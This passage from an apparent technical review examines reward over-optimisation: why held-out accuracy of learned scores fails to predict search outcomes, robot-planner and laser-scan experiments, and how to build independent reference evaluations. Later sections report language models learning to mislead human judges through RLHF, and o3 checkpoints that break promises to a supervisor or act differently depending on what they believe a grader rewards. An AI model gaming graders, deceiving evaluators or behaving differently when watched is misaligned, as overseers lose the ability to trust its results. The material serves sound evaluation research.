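The guarantees in this section all depend on distance from the starting policy, so they offer little protection if that policy often produces outputs that the score overrates. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are accurate, with a true value of 1 and a score of 1. The other half are flattering but wrong, with a true value of 0 and a score of 2. A cap of 0.1 nats on the distance lets the share of flattering answers rise from 50% to 72%, which lowers the average true value from 0.5 to 0.28. If only one answer in a thousand had been flattering at the start, the same cap would have kept their share below 4%.

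A chi-squared cap doesn't solve this problem. The move from 50% to 72% is a chi-squared distance of only 0.19, and even a policy that always flatters is at a distance of just 1. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because the score and the true value are negatively correlated under the starting policy. Bakshi and Bose likewise prove that no search can guarantee a gain unless the correlation over the planner's proposals is positive. Checking this requires measuring the true value of some of the starting policy's outputs.

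## Whether accuracy on held-out data predicts what a search will do

Engineers can usually calculate a score's held-out accuracy from comparisons they already have. If high accuracy meant that a search would go well, they could approve a score before searching, without new measurements of true value.

### Why a more accurate score should support more search

The Gaussian example gives the best case for this. When true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the accuracy on correctly labelled pairs determines the correlation between score and true value:

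correlation = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

An accuracy of 60% gives a correlation of 0.31, 75% gives 0.71 and 90% gives 0.95. For any n, the gain from best-of-n is the gain it would achieve with an error-free score multiplied by this correlation. Under these assumptions, an engineer who knows the accuracy can calculate what fraction of the gain will be lost to the score's errors.

Some experiments suggest that accuracy does predict how well a search will do. Gao and colleagues found that larger scoring models and more comparisons, which usually raise accuracy, also made over-optimisation milder. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on which a scoring model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They tested 113 scoring models on it, then used each one to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other sets of tasks. Models with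 higher benchmark accuracy tended to choose better answers (correlation 0.87).

Accuracy also did well in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), where it was the best of several measures of a score at predicting how much people liked the language model trained on that score. A score's results in its weakest areas seemed to predict this better than its average results did, probably because training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

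### How an accurate score can still fail

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical argument against relying on such tests. They prove that a low enough average error on the test data guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed error, however small, a score can have that error on some realistic distributions and still lead the search to a bad policy.

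Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, all equally common in the test data, with true values from 0 to 0.9. A score is exact on 999 of them but gives the worst answer a 1. Its average error is only 0.001, yet a hard search returns the worst answer every time. The score also ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, because the worst answer appears in only 0.2% of them. A test of 500 random pairs has a 37% chance of including no pair that the score ranks wrongly.

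With 1,000 answers, the engineer would need an average error below 0.0001 to be sure that no answer's score is off by more than 0.1. That may be possible. But a language model that chooses each token from 50,000 can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers, so the required average error would be far too small to measure. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises movement away from the starting policy. Their theorems concern the worst case, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary training produces a score with these problems.

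A highly accurate score can also make training too slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if a score gives nearly the same number to everything the policy is likely to produce, training barely moves the policy, even if the ranking is perfect. Their lower bound on training time grows tenfold when the variance of the scores falls a thousandfold. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order.

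In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five scoring models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. The model trained only on the dataset ranked 76% of dataset pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own answers. Scores of this kind improved the policy little and tended to cause over-optimisation. A sixth score ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was low and it raised true value more slowly than less accurate scores did.

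Across the six scores, the gain in true value after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset, 0.83 with the variance of the scores, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because the researchers built the sixth score to be accurate and slow. One pass is also early in training, before a less accurate score has had time to do much harm.

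### What accuracy benchmarks have missed

Benchmark accuracy predicted policy quality less well in Malik and colleagues' experiments with PPO. They trained one language model with 17 different scoring models. Scoring models with benchmark results from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Policies were much worse when the scoring model came from a different family of language models than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts, and this group included some of the most accurate scoring models. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but does not ensure it. They report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their figures would not show whether a score ruined the policy later in training.

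The choice of test prompts matters too. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the results of training, while accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted them much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests judgments of whether an answer suits a particular user, and reports that accuracy on its test has a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older datasets adapted to the same purpose predicted these results less well.

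Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined which answers a test should contain. They trained ten scoring models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true score for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of PPO, but scores with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Testing on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve the prediction, and the quality of the answers mattered more. Pairs of a very good and a middling answer best predicted the results of PPO, while pairs of a middling and a poor answer best predicted those of best-of-n. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on how the score ranks the best answers.

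A better test can therefore predict more about what a search will do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 scoring models for mathematics. For each model, they plotted the learned score and the true value of the chosen answer as the number of candidate answers, n, grew. They then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true-value curve. This measures over-optimisation directly but requires more than 500,000 scored answers per model, so they looked for a smaller test that would predict it.

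Accuracy on the standard pairs, which set a human solution against a faulty one by GPT-4, explained 3% of the variation for one policy and 1% for another. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of machine-written versions, so a score could separate many pairs by length without checking the mathematics. A test that required three correct solutions from various models to outscore three wrong ones explained 94% and 84% of the variation for the same two policies. This is encouraging for subjects in which answers are clearly right or wrong. Kim and colleagues also report that the tests that best predicted over-optimisation were not the ones that best predicted the results of PPO.

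Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, report the clearest failure of accuracy. They compared two scoring models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer:

| Scoring model | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Right choice for a wrong reason | Policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 40%, 20%, 37% | Kept improving |
| RRM-32B | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% | 59%, 37%, 62% | Collapsed |

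The third column gives the share of correct choices whose reasoning did not match a reference explanation. In one example, the scoring model prefers the more sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on this score could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

Across seven scoring models, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of training. A stricter measure, which counts a choice only if the reasoning is right too, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. RRM-32B accounts for much of this contrast, because its accuracy did not predict that it would fail in training. Accuracy predicted the results fairly well among the other six models, which did work. For these six, Lai and colleagues' figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure.

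### The robot planner

Most of these studies use a larger model or a set of benchmarks to stand in for true value. Bakshi and Bose's simulator computes true value exactly, so they can compare each learned score with a perfect one. Besides the drawer, their four other main tasks were sliding a plate, opening a window, and making a simulated two-legged runner and one-legged hopper move forward.

For each walker, the scoring models learned from 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips labelled by crowd workers. These labels matched the true order on 73% of the runner's pairs and 64% of the hopper's. For the arm, the fallible labelling program matched the true order on 86% to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose's own blind labels were much more accurate. One of them labelled 300 drawer pairs, called 18% of them ties, and ordered 97.6% of the rest correctly. The other produced a second set of labels that was as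 accurate, and the two agreed on all 73 pairs for which both gave a preference.

The table gives the average true return. Gentle search is a temperature of 3 and hard search is 0.01.

| Task and labels | Starting policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
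| Drawer, 500 program labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 program labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search with the learned score lowered the return in every row. With the perfect score, it lowered the return only on the hopper, from 575 to 396. The planner looks just 20 steps ahead there, which is too short to include the fall that a fast hop leads to. In the other rows, hard search with a perfect score beat the starting policy, so the learned scores caused the drops in return.

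The score trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 0.97, but it did the most damage. Under hard search the drawer opened in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 10 of 10 for the starting policy. The arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle. The result was the same at every temperature of 0.1 or below, and when the score was trained on all 500 labels from both people. Gentle search did no harm but didn't help either, since giving all the plans equal weight earned almost the same return.

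Human labels sometimes led to better results than the program's. On the plate task, hard search earned 1,066 with a score learned from 300 human labels, compared with 499 with a score learned from the program's labels on the same pairs. With a score learned from both people's 500 labels, hard search earned only 681.

The score's input also mattered. Bakshi and Bose used the same 500 program labels for the drawer to train a score that takes camera images as input. Its held-out accuracy was 0.87, close to the 0.88 of the score that receives the arm's position directly. Hard search opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs with the image score and in 11 of 20 with the position score.

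### The pairs that people could not tell apart

People's mistakes can't explain the failure on the drawer, because they made so few. Bakshi and Bose retrained the score on different versions of the same 300 pairs, of which the labeller had called 55 ties:

| Training labels | Drawer opened under hard search |
|---|---|
| The person's labels, including 55 ties | 0 of 20 |
| All 300 pairs in their true order | 6 of 10 |
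| True order, without 55 random pairs | 6 of 10 |
| True order, without the 55 tied pairs | 0 of 10 |

Correcting the few wrong labels did not help as long as the tied pairs were missing. Removing 55 pairs at random did no harm, so the amount of data wasn't the problem. The scoring model had to learn the order of the close pairs, which the person could not supply. A tie trains the model to rate both clips equally.

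This planner has to make close comparisons because its 256 plans are all small variations on what the starting policy would do. Choosing among them is more like judging the 55 tied pairs than telling a good run from a bad one. Accuracy can't be measured on tied pairs, which have no winner, so the figure of 0.97 describes only the easier comparisons.

Hard search succeeded in six of ten runs with every pair in its true order, and in none of the other ten. This difference is unlikely to be luck, but each set of ten runs shares five scoring models and two starting positions, so the evidence is weaker than ten independent trials would give. Four runs failed even with every pair in its true order, so the ties explain only part of the loss.

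### Measuring the score on the planner's own plans

Accuracy did not predict the outcome, but another number did much better. Bakshi and Bose took the plans that the planner considered along the starting policy's runs and calculated the correlation between each plan's learned score and its true value. For a weak search, the covariance rule turns this correlation into a forecast:

gain in true value ≈ √2 × correlation × spread of true values × d

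Here d is again the square root of the KL distance from equal weights on all the plans. The forecast slope was within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of 13 settings.

The score from 500 program labels had an accuracy of 0.88, but its correlation over the planner's plans was only 0.07. The correlation would have been about 0.93 if the plans had resembled the labelled clips and the normal model had held. A correlation of 0.07 means ranking about 52% of pairs correctly, which is barely better than chance. At d = 0.5, the forecast gain is 0.05 standard deviations. The hopper's score had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward at each step on the labelled data, but its correlation over the plans was 0.66, for a forecast gain of 0.47 standard deviations.

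A positive gain from selection can still leave the robot worse off than it would be without search. The planner makes its variations by adding noise to the starting policy's plan, and on most tasks the noise lowered true value by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations. Selecting by score recovered only part of this loss. On the window task, the noise lowered true value by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, so search helped with every number of labels. The return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 under hard search. Most of the states in that task lay outside the labelled data even without search, so leaving the data doesn't by itself make a score exploitable.

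The correlation predicts the early effects of a search better than the later ones. As the search gets stronger, it puts more weight on the few plans with the highest scores, and the robot reaches states that the starting policy never visited. In every setting where search did harm, except the runner, the scores ranked plans less accurately on those new states than on the states the starting policy visited. An engineer who measures the correlation only on the starting policy's runs may therefore overestimate how well the scores will rank plans during a search.

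More labels made search safer on the drawer task, but no number of labels was safe for both the drawer and plate tasks. According to curves fitted to the measured returns, a weak search on the drawer began to beat equal weights at about 1,200 program labels, and with 2,000 labels hard search earned 948, more than the starting policy. On the plate task, 2,000 labels were still not enough, and hard search earned 319.

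Feng and colleagues similarly found that the data that most improved the fit of scoring models did little to improve their top-ranked design. They gave the models 32 extra true values. Values for random designs improved the average fit most but reduced the top-ranked design's shortfall by only 0.05. Values for designs chosen by expected improvement reduced it by 0.41 but hardly changed the fit.

Checking the starting policy's own behaviour can also help in training. *CriticHack* (2026) describes using a score that judges camera images to train a policy to open a drawer. The score passed both of the usual checks, since it separated successes from failures and the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points during training. But the policy also became more likely to act on the wrong object. Training shifts a policy towards any outcome that scores above those it can replace, so both successes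 and wrong-object failures replaced the lowest-scoring failures, even though successes scored highest. Scoring the starting policy's failures before training would have shown that wrong-object failures scored above some of the others.

### Comparing the fixes

Bakshi and Bose tried several ways of making hard search safer. The cautious ensemble subtracts one standard deviation from the mean of five scores. The calibrated rule is the stopping rule based on the error spread. The table gives true returns and, for the arm, the share of successful runs in brackets.

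| Method | Runner | Hopper | Drawer, program labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| No fix | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Straight-line weights, mean of five scores | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
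| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The cautious ensemble fixed the failure on the drawer task with program labels but not with human ones. Bakshi and Bose attribute this to the two scores failing in different ways. With program labels, the arm went to an unvisited corner that the score overrated, and the five scoring models disagreed about it. With human labels, the planner kept choosing plans that looked slightly better by chance and whose apparent advantage disappeared when it planned again. The models disagreed little about these plans, so the penalty had little effect. In that case, the score's estimate of the run fell along with the true return, so an engineer can't rely on a rising score to detect this kind of failure.

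To calibrate the rule, Bakshi and Bose rank 100 pairs of the planner's own plans by true value and find the share that the score orders correctly. The sine formula turns this share into a correlation. If it is zero or less, the planner doesn't search. Otherwise, the correlation gives the error spread:

error spread = score spread × √(1 − correlation²)

If the score ranks 75% of pairs correctly, the spread of its errors is 71% of the score's own spread. If it ranks 60% correctly, the figure is 95%, which allows very little search. With 100 pairs, the share ranked correctly has a standard error of about five percentage points. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.07 from zero would take about 2,000 pairs, but a score that weak is hardly worth searching with.

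The calibrated rule is the only fix in the table that succeeded in every run on the arm. Much of its safety came from searching little. With human labels it did not search at all, and its return of 852 is the same as with equal weights. On the drawer and the plate, running the starting policy unchanged did better than any fix in the table.

Labeling clips from the search helped more than making the score cautious. Bakshi and Bose trained a score on 250 pairs of clips from the drawer task, let the planner search with it, and had the program label 250 pairs of clips from the resulting runs. Hard search returned 834 with a score trained on all 500 pairs, compared with 504 with a score trained on 500 pairs from the original data. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. That return is higher than the starting policy's and about the same as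 with 2,000 of the original labels. This result comes from one task labeled by a program, and the planner's clips might be harder for people to judge.

### Calibration by the person who labelled the training data

For most of the calibration tests, Bakshi and Bose ranked the 100 pairs using the simulator's true values, which a real robot would not have. When one of them ranked the pairs by eye instead, the rule relied too heavily on the score trained on that person's labels, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other ranked them, the rule allowed very little search, and the drawer opened in all 10.

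A person who misjudges something when labelling will probably misjudge it again when checking, so the score and the check agree and the estimated correlation is too high. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about chatbots, where human approval is both the training signal and the test. Random errors in the check are less dangerous, because they lower the estimated correlation and make the planner more cautious.

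Ties did harm here too. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the pairs they decided were the clearer ones, on which the score looked better than it was. After Bakshi and Bose corrected for the share of ties, the first person's rankings were enough to open the drawer in all ten runs. The correction worked even though the same person supplied both sets of labels, so ties may have caused more of the failure than a shared bias did. Each person decided only about 30 pairs, so some of the difference between the two people could also be chance.

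These results come from simulated robots with small scoring networks, and only two people supplied the arm's human labels. The study shows that a score with 97% held-out accuracy can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often the scores that guide real robots or chatbots fail this way.

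## What a reference evaluation can detect and what it can miss

A score can do well on held-out data and still mislead a search, so designers have to measure the true value of the policies the search finds. A reference evaluation helps only where it is right and the score is wrong, so its independence from the score matters as much as its accuracy.

### Four kinds of reference

| Reference | Main cost | How it can go wrong | Errors in common with the score |
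|---|---|---|---|
| The true function | Often low, but rarely available | It can't, if it defines the goal | None |
| Running or simulating the output | Seconds to days of computing | Tests leave cases out and simulators simplify | Any simulator errors that the score has learned |
| A larger model | One or more model calls | It overrates fluent failures | Often many, if both models learned from similar text |
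| People | Minutes to hours of attention | They get tired, disagree and can be persuaded | Many, if the score learned from the same people |

The true function is available mainly in games and simulated tasks, where the designers wrote the rule for success. Running the output is the next best check, but it isn't always safe. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that on a live customer-service system, checking whether an agent can issue a refund may mean issuing a real one.

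Using a larger model as the judge avoids this danger because the model only reads a record of what the agent did. But Quinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are biased towards long, confident answers and towards their own text.

A less accurate reference can be the better choice if its errors are unrelated to the score's. Suppose a score overrates padded answers. Given enough answers, a cruder check that ignores length will reveal the problem, while a larger model that judges most answers correctly but also overrates padding will miss it.

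### Following both numbers through a search

The basic test compares the learned score with the reference at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy. At each checkpoint, engineers run the policy on new tasks and record both scores for the same outputs. They need new outputs because the policy has changed since the previous checkpoint, and new tasks because those from the training set could make the policy look better than it is.

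If the score and true value both rise, the search is still helping, even if the gap between them widens. If the score rises while true value stays flat, the search is achieving nothing, and if true value falls, the search is over-optimising. The score and true value can also fall together, as they did when Bakshi and Bose's robot arm used human labels, so engineers should watch true value and not only the gap.

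In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They scored its answers with a hand-written formula rather than a learned model. The formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The score rose steadily during training, while accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7%.

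Most of the fall came from missing answers. Before training, 90% of responses gave a yes or no in the required format, but only 11% did afterwards. The responses had grown to the 256-token limit, which could cut off the answer at the end. The reference evaluation showed that the policy had failed, but not whether it had learned to avoid answering or had run out of tokens before answering. Repeating the test with a higher limit would help settle this.

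Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a second measure of true value, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The same collapse barely shows on this measure. The policy went from 50% right and 40% wrong, an average of 0.10, to 7% right and 4% wrong, an average of 0.03. Designers therefore have to decide how bad a missing answer is before they can tell whether true value has fallen.

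### Measuring the gap

Some researchers combine the two curves into one number. Sahoo and Shenk's "Regret Gap" is

gap = rise in score − α × rise in true value

The constant α converts true value into the units of the score. Its estimate is the covariance of the two curves over the first 10% of training, divided by the variance of true value over the same period. If the score rises by 2 whenever true value rises by 1, α is 2, and the gap stays at zero as long as this continues.

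This assumes that the score and true value move together early in training. In the paper's own run, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the score rose. If the early data give a negative α, a later fall in true value makes the gap smaller. If true value hardly changes at first, α is mostly noise.

They also calculate a rolling correlation between the score and true value over the latest 128 outputs. It ended at −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero because the standard error for 128 independent outputs is about 0.09. A correlation near zero means the score no longer favours better outputs, not that true value is falling. A positive correlation can also mislead if it arises because easy questions get high values on both measures. The search has to choose between answers to the same question, and the score may rank those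 no better than chance.

Sahoo and colleagues' study of cautious training measures a "Goodhart gap", which compares the score and true value relative to their starting values. One weakness of this measure is the score's arbitrary zero point. Another is that noise inflates the total over the run, because the total counts only the steps where the gap is positive. If the true gap is zero but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total grows by about 0.04 per step, or about 40 over 1,000 steps.

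Plotting the two curves separately, each with its margin of error, avoids these problems.

### How many trials it takes

The margin of error depends on the number of trials. Suppose a policy's success rate falls from 70% to 65%. Engineers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With independent trials, each checkpoint needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370 trials

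The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% would take only about 90 trials per checkpoint, so a small reference evaluation can detect a large drop but not a slow decline.

Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. Tasks on which both succeed or both fail provide no evidence about which checkpoint is better, so a paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the tasks whose result changed. In each row of the table, the success rate falls by five points.

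| Tasks that went from success to failure | Tasks that went from failure to success | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | 19.5% | 1,380 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 6% | 1% | 220 |

Pairing helps when both checkpoints tend to succeed on the same tasks, which is likely if they come from the same run. It saves nothing in the top row, where their successes are unrelated.

In Sahoo and Shenk's comparison, 141 questions went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If training had made no difference, the changes would have split about evenly. Quinn and colleagues compared two judges whose verdicts differed on only three runs, all in favour of the same judge. That happens by chance one time in four. Even when all the differences go in the same direction, at least six are needed to reach the 5% significance level.

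Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 40%. Lowering the level to 0.5% per check brings it back to about 5%, but raises the number of trials required from 1,370 to about 2,330.

### A laser score tested on the policy's own designs

A small reference evaluation can still be informative. *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a manufacturing process in which a laser deposits metal in parallel tracks. The order of the tracks affects how much the part warps, and engineers can judge an order only after the whole part has cooled. Wu and colleagues simulated 552 orders, trained a score on the results, and used PPO to train a policy that proposes new orders, with feedback only from the learned score.

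The score's rank correlation with the simulator was 0.88 on held-out data but only 0.28 on 32 new orders from the policy, eight for each of four part sizes.

| Tracks | Orders already simulated | Rank correlation on held-out data | Rank of the policy's best order among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78 | 0.82 | 6th |
| 16 | 78 | 0.79 | 2nd |
| 24 | 190 | 0.84 | 134th |
| 40 | 206 | 0.95 | 147th |

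The score was most accurate on held-out data for the 40-track part, but none of the policy's orders for that part came close to the best known ones.

The drop from 0.88 to 0.28 doesn't prove that the score's errors grew. With only 32 orders, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Selection also lowers a correlation by itself, because candidates chosen for high scores have similar scores. If the standard deviation of the 32 orders' scores were about 16% of that in the held-out data, the correlation would fall this far with errors of the same size.

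The poor ranks for the two larger parts are stronger evidence that something went wrong, but they have two possible explanations. The score may have overrated those orders, or the policy may have failed to find orders with high scores. Comparing the predicted and simulated results for each part's order would distinguish between these explanations.

Checking against the simulator can't detect the simulator's own errors either. The score was learned from the simulator, so it will have picked up any systematic mistake in how the simulator models heat, and the two would agree despite the mistake. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested any of the orders on a real machine.

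### Paying for checks

When checks take a lot of resources, designers have to choose which kind to use. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes an audit, which reveals one hidden fact during the task, from a verification, which reveals the outcome afterwards. For a robot that inspects buildings, taking a sensor reading before opening a door would be an audit, and finding out later whether the inspection succeeded would be a verification. Every attempt, audit and verification uses resources. The learner also sees a score that uses none but may be biased. It must return a policy with a guaranteed limit on how far it falls short of the best one.

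Wang proves that audits alone can't always support such a guarantee. Suppose two worlds produce identical scores and audit results, but whatever succeeds in one fails in the other. Any policy's success rates in the two worlds add up to at most 100%, so it succeeds at most half the time in at least one of them. A learner that never verifies an outcome can't tell the worlds apart, so if the best policy in each succeeds 90% of the time, the learner can't guarantee a policy within 40 points of the best. Verification is unnecessary only if the designers already know how the facts they can audit determine success.

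But audits are often the cheaper way to learn what matters. In one of Wang's models, the outcome depends on a combination of several hidden events, each of which an early report predicts imperfectly. With three events, each with a correlation of 0.6 with its report, the verified outcome has a correlation of only 0.6³, or 0.22, with the right combination of reports, and none with any single report. The number of observations needed is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the correlation, so learning from outcomes takes nearly eight times as many observations as learning from audits. In Wang's simulations with four events, learning from outcomes alone cost 87 times as much.

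Designers can also verify a random sample and correct the score for the rest. If they verify 5% of responses, they can use

estimate = score, for an unverified response

estimate = score + (true value − score) / 0.05, for a verified response

Suppose a worthless response has a score of 0.9. The estimate is 0.9 in 95% of cases and −17.1 in the other 5%, which averages exactly zero, so the policy gains nothing on average from the inflated score. Wang tested this approach by training a language model on arithmetic with an exploitable scoring model. Accuracy fell from 82% to 32% when training used the score alone, but reached 98% when 5% of the responses were verified, the same as with full verification.

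The correction requires a sound verifier, which is available for arithmetic. The estimates are also noisy because large corrections are rare, and small changes take longer to detect with a small sample. If 5% of responses are verified, collecting 1,370 verified responses requires about 27,400 in total.

### When the reference shares the score's errors

More trials reduce random error, but they don't reduce errors that the reference shares with the score. Sahoo and Shenk built a warning measure from citations, jargon and length, the same features their score used. Length affected the measure most, and training pushed length to the limit. The measure therefore ended near its maximum for nearly every response and could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

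Sahoo and Shenk's citation check also failed, because it tested only whether a citation had a plausible form. All 12 case names it found in the trained policy's responses passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. They recommend looking up each citation in a database of cases, which neither the policy nor the score controls.

To make the reference less likely to share the score's errors, designers should choose one that relies on different evidence, such as a test run or a physical measurement. They can also add outputs with known faults to the evaluation, such as wrong answers padded to twice their length. If the padded versions pass the reference more often than the originals, the reference shares the score's bias toward length. This check works only for faults that somebody has thought of, so designers should also examine a few of the policy's highest-scoring outputs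 as thoroughly as they can.

### When wrong answers persuade the judge

A judge can be accurate when a search starts and become less accurate as the policy changes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) showed this with human judges who had three to ten minutes per answer. After RLHF, the judges approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. Training rewarded the models for approval, even when the judges approved wrong answers that looked right, though nobody had trained the models to mislead.

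A change in the judge's error rates can hide a real decline in a policy's success rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes and 17% of failures. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time then appears to succeed 68% of the time. If the true rate falls to 65% while the share of failures the judge passes rises to 30%, the apparent rate goes up to 69%.

Designers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

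true success rate = (apparent rate − share of failures passed) / (share of successes passed − share of failures passed)

For the later policy, this gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 65%. If they used the old figure of 17% instead of 30%, they would get 71% and conclude that the policy had improved. So they have to remeasure the error rates at each checkpoint, using the current policy's answers to problems with known solutions. Judges who have more time or can run the program themselves should also be harder to persuade.

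Later work on model judges addresses the same kind of error. Quinn and colleagues argue that how often a judge passes failed runs matters more than its overall accuracy, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use, while a false fail usually means only another attempt. They rewrote a judge's instructions repeatedly, keeping the versions that agreed better with the real outcomes of recorded runs. On new customer-service runs, the false-pass rate fell from 17.3% with standard instructions to 11.5%. They describe this as roughly halving the rate, but it is a reduction of about a third, and it rests on the three runs mentioned earlier. The same small language model served as both agent and judge, which makes shared errors more likely. Grounding the judge in real outcomes is sensible, but this test was too small to show that it works.

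### When the reference also chooses the checkpoint

When engineers use a reference evaluation to choose the best checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint's measured success rate is too high on average, even if the reference is unbiased. This is the optimizer's curse again, with checkpoints as the options. Suppose the starting policy succeeds 67% of the time and training has lowered this to 65% at all 20 checkpoints. If the engineers test each checkpoint on a separate set of 500 tasks, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.1 points. The highest of the 20 rates will average about 69%, so the chosen checkpoint will look better than the starting policy although it is worse.

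The bias is smaller if every checkpoint faces the same tasks, because the checkpoints then share part of the error. But if engineers adjust the training settings whenever the reference score falls, they are using the reference to search for settings, and they will gradually favour ones that happen to suit those tasks.

The solution is to test the chosen checkpoint again on tasks that weren't used to choose it, and to report that result. In this example, the second result would average 65%. Wang counts the resources a learner uses to train a policy separately from those it uses to certify the finished one, which shows how much the certification requires. Wang also uses confidence limits that stay valid however often an engineer checks the results, so the engineer can stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear enough.

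### When the policy responds to being graded

The remaining problem arises only with policies that can represent the evaluation itself. A language model may behave differently when it expects to be graded, so a reference evaluation can miss how it behaves otherwise. The problem doesn't arise for a turbine blade, which performs the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike, so good results don't show which one is being tested. The two act differently only when the model believes that what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers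 want.

To create such a conflict, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user, that prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = share of code in the style when the grader prefers it − share when the other authority prefers it

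The documents described preferences but never showed the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues did not state the preferences in the prompt, because models may recognise that as a test. In one trial, a model called the stated preference a trap and avoided it.

They applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew during the run, whether the opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those three authorities changed comparatively little.

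The next test was of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

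Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents about a grader that values honesty lowered the rate to 9%. A designer who saw only the 9% would conclude that the model keeps its promises. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

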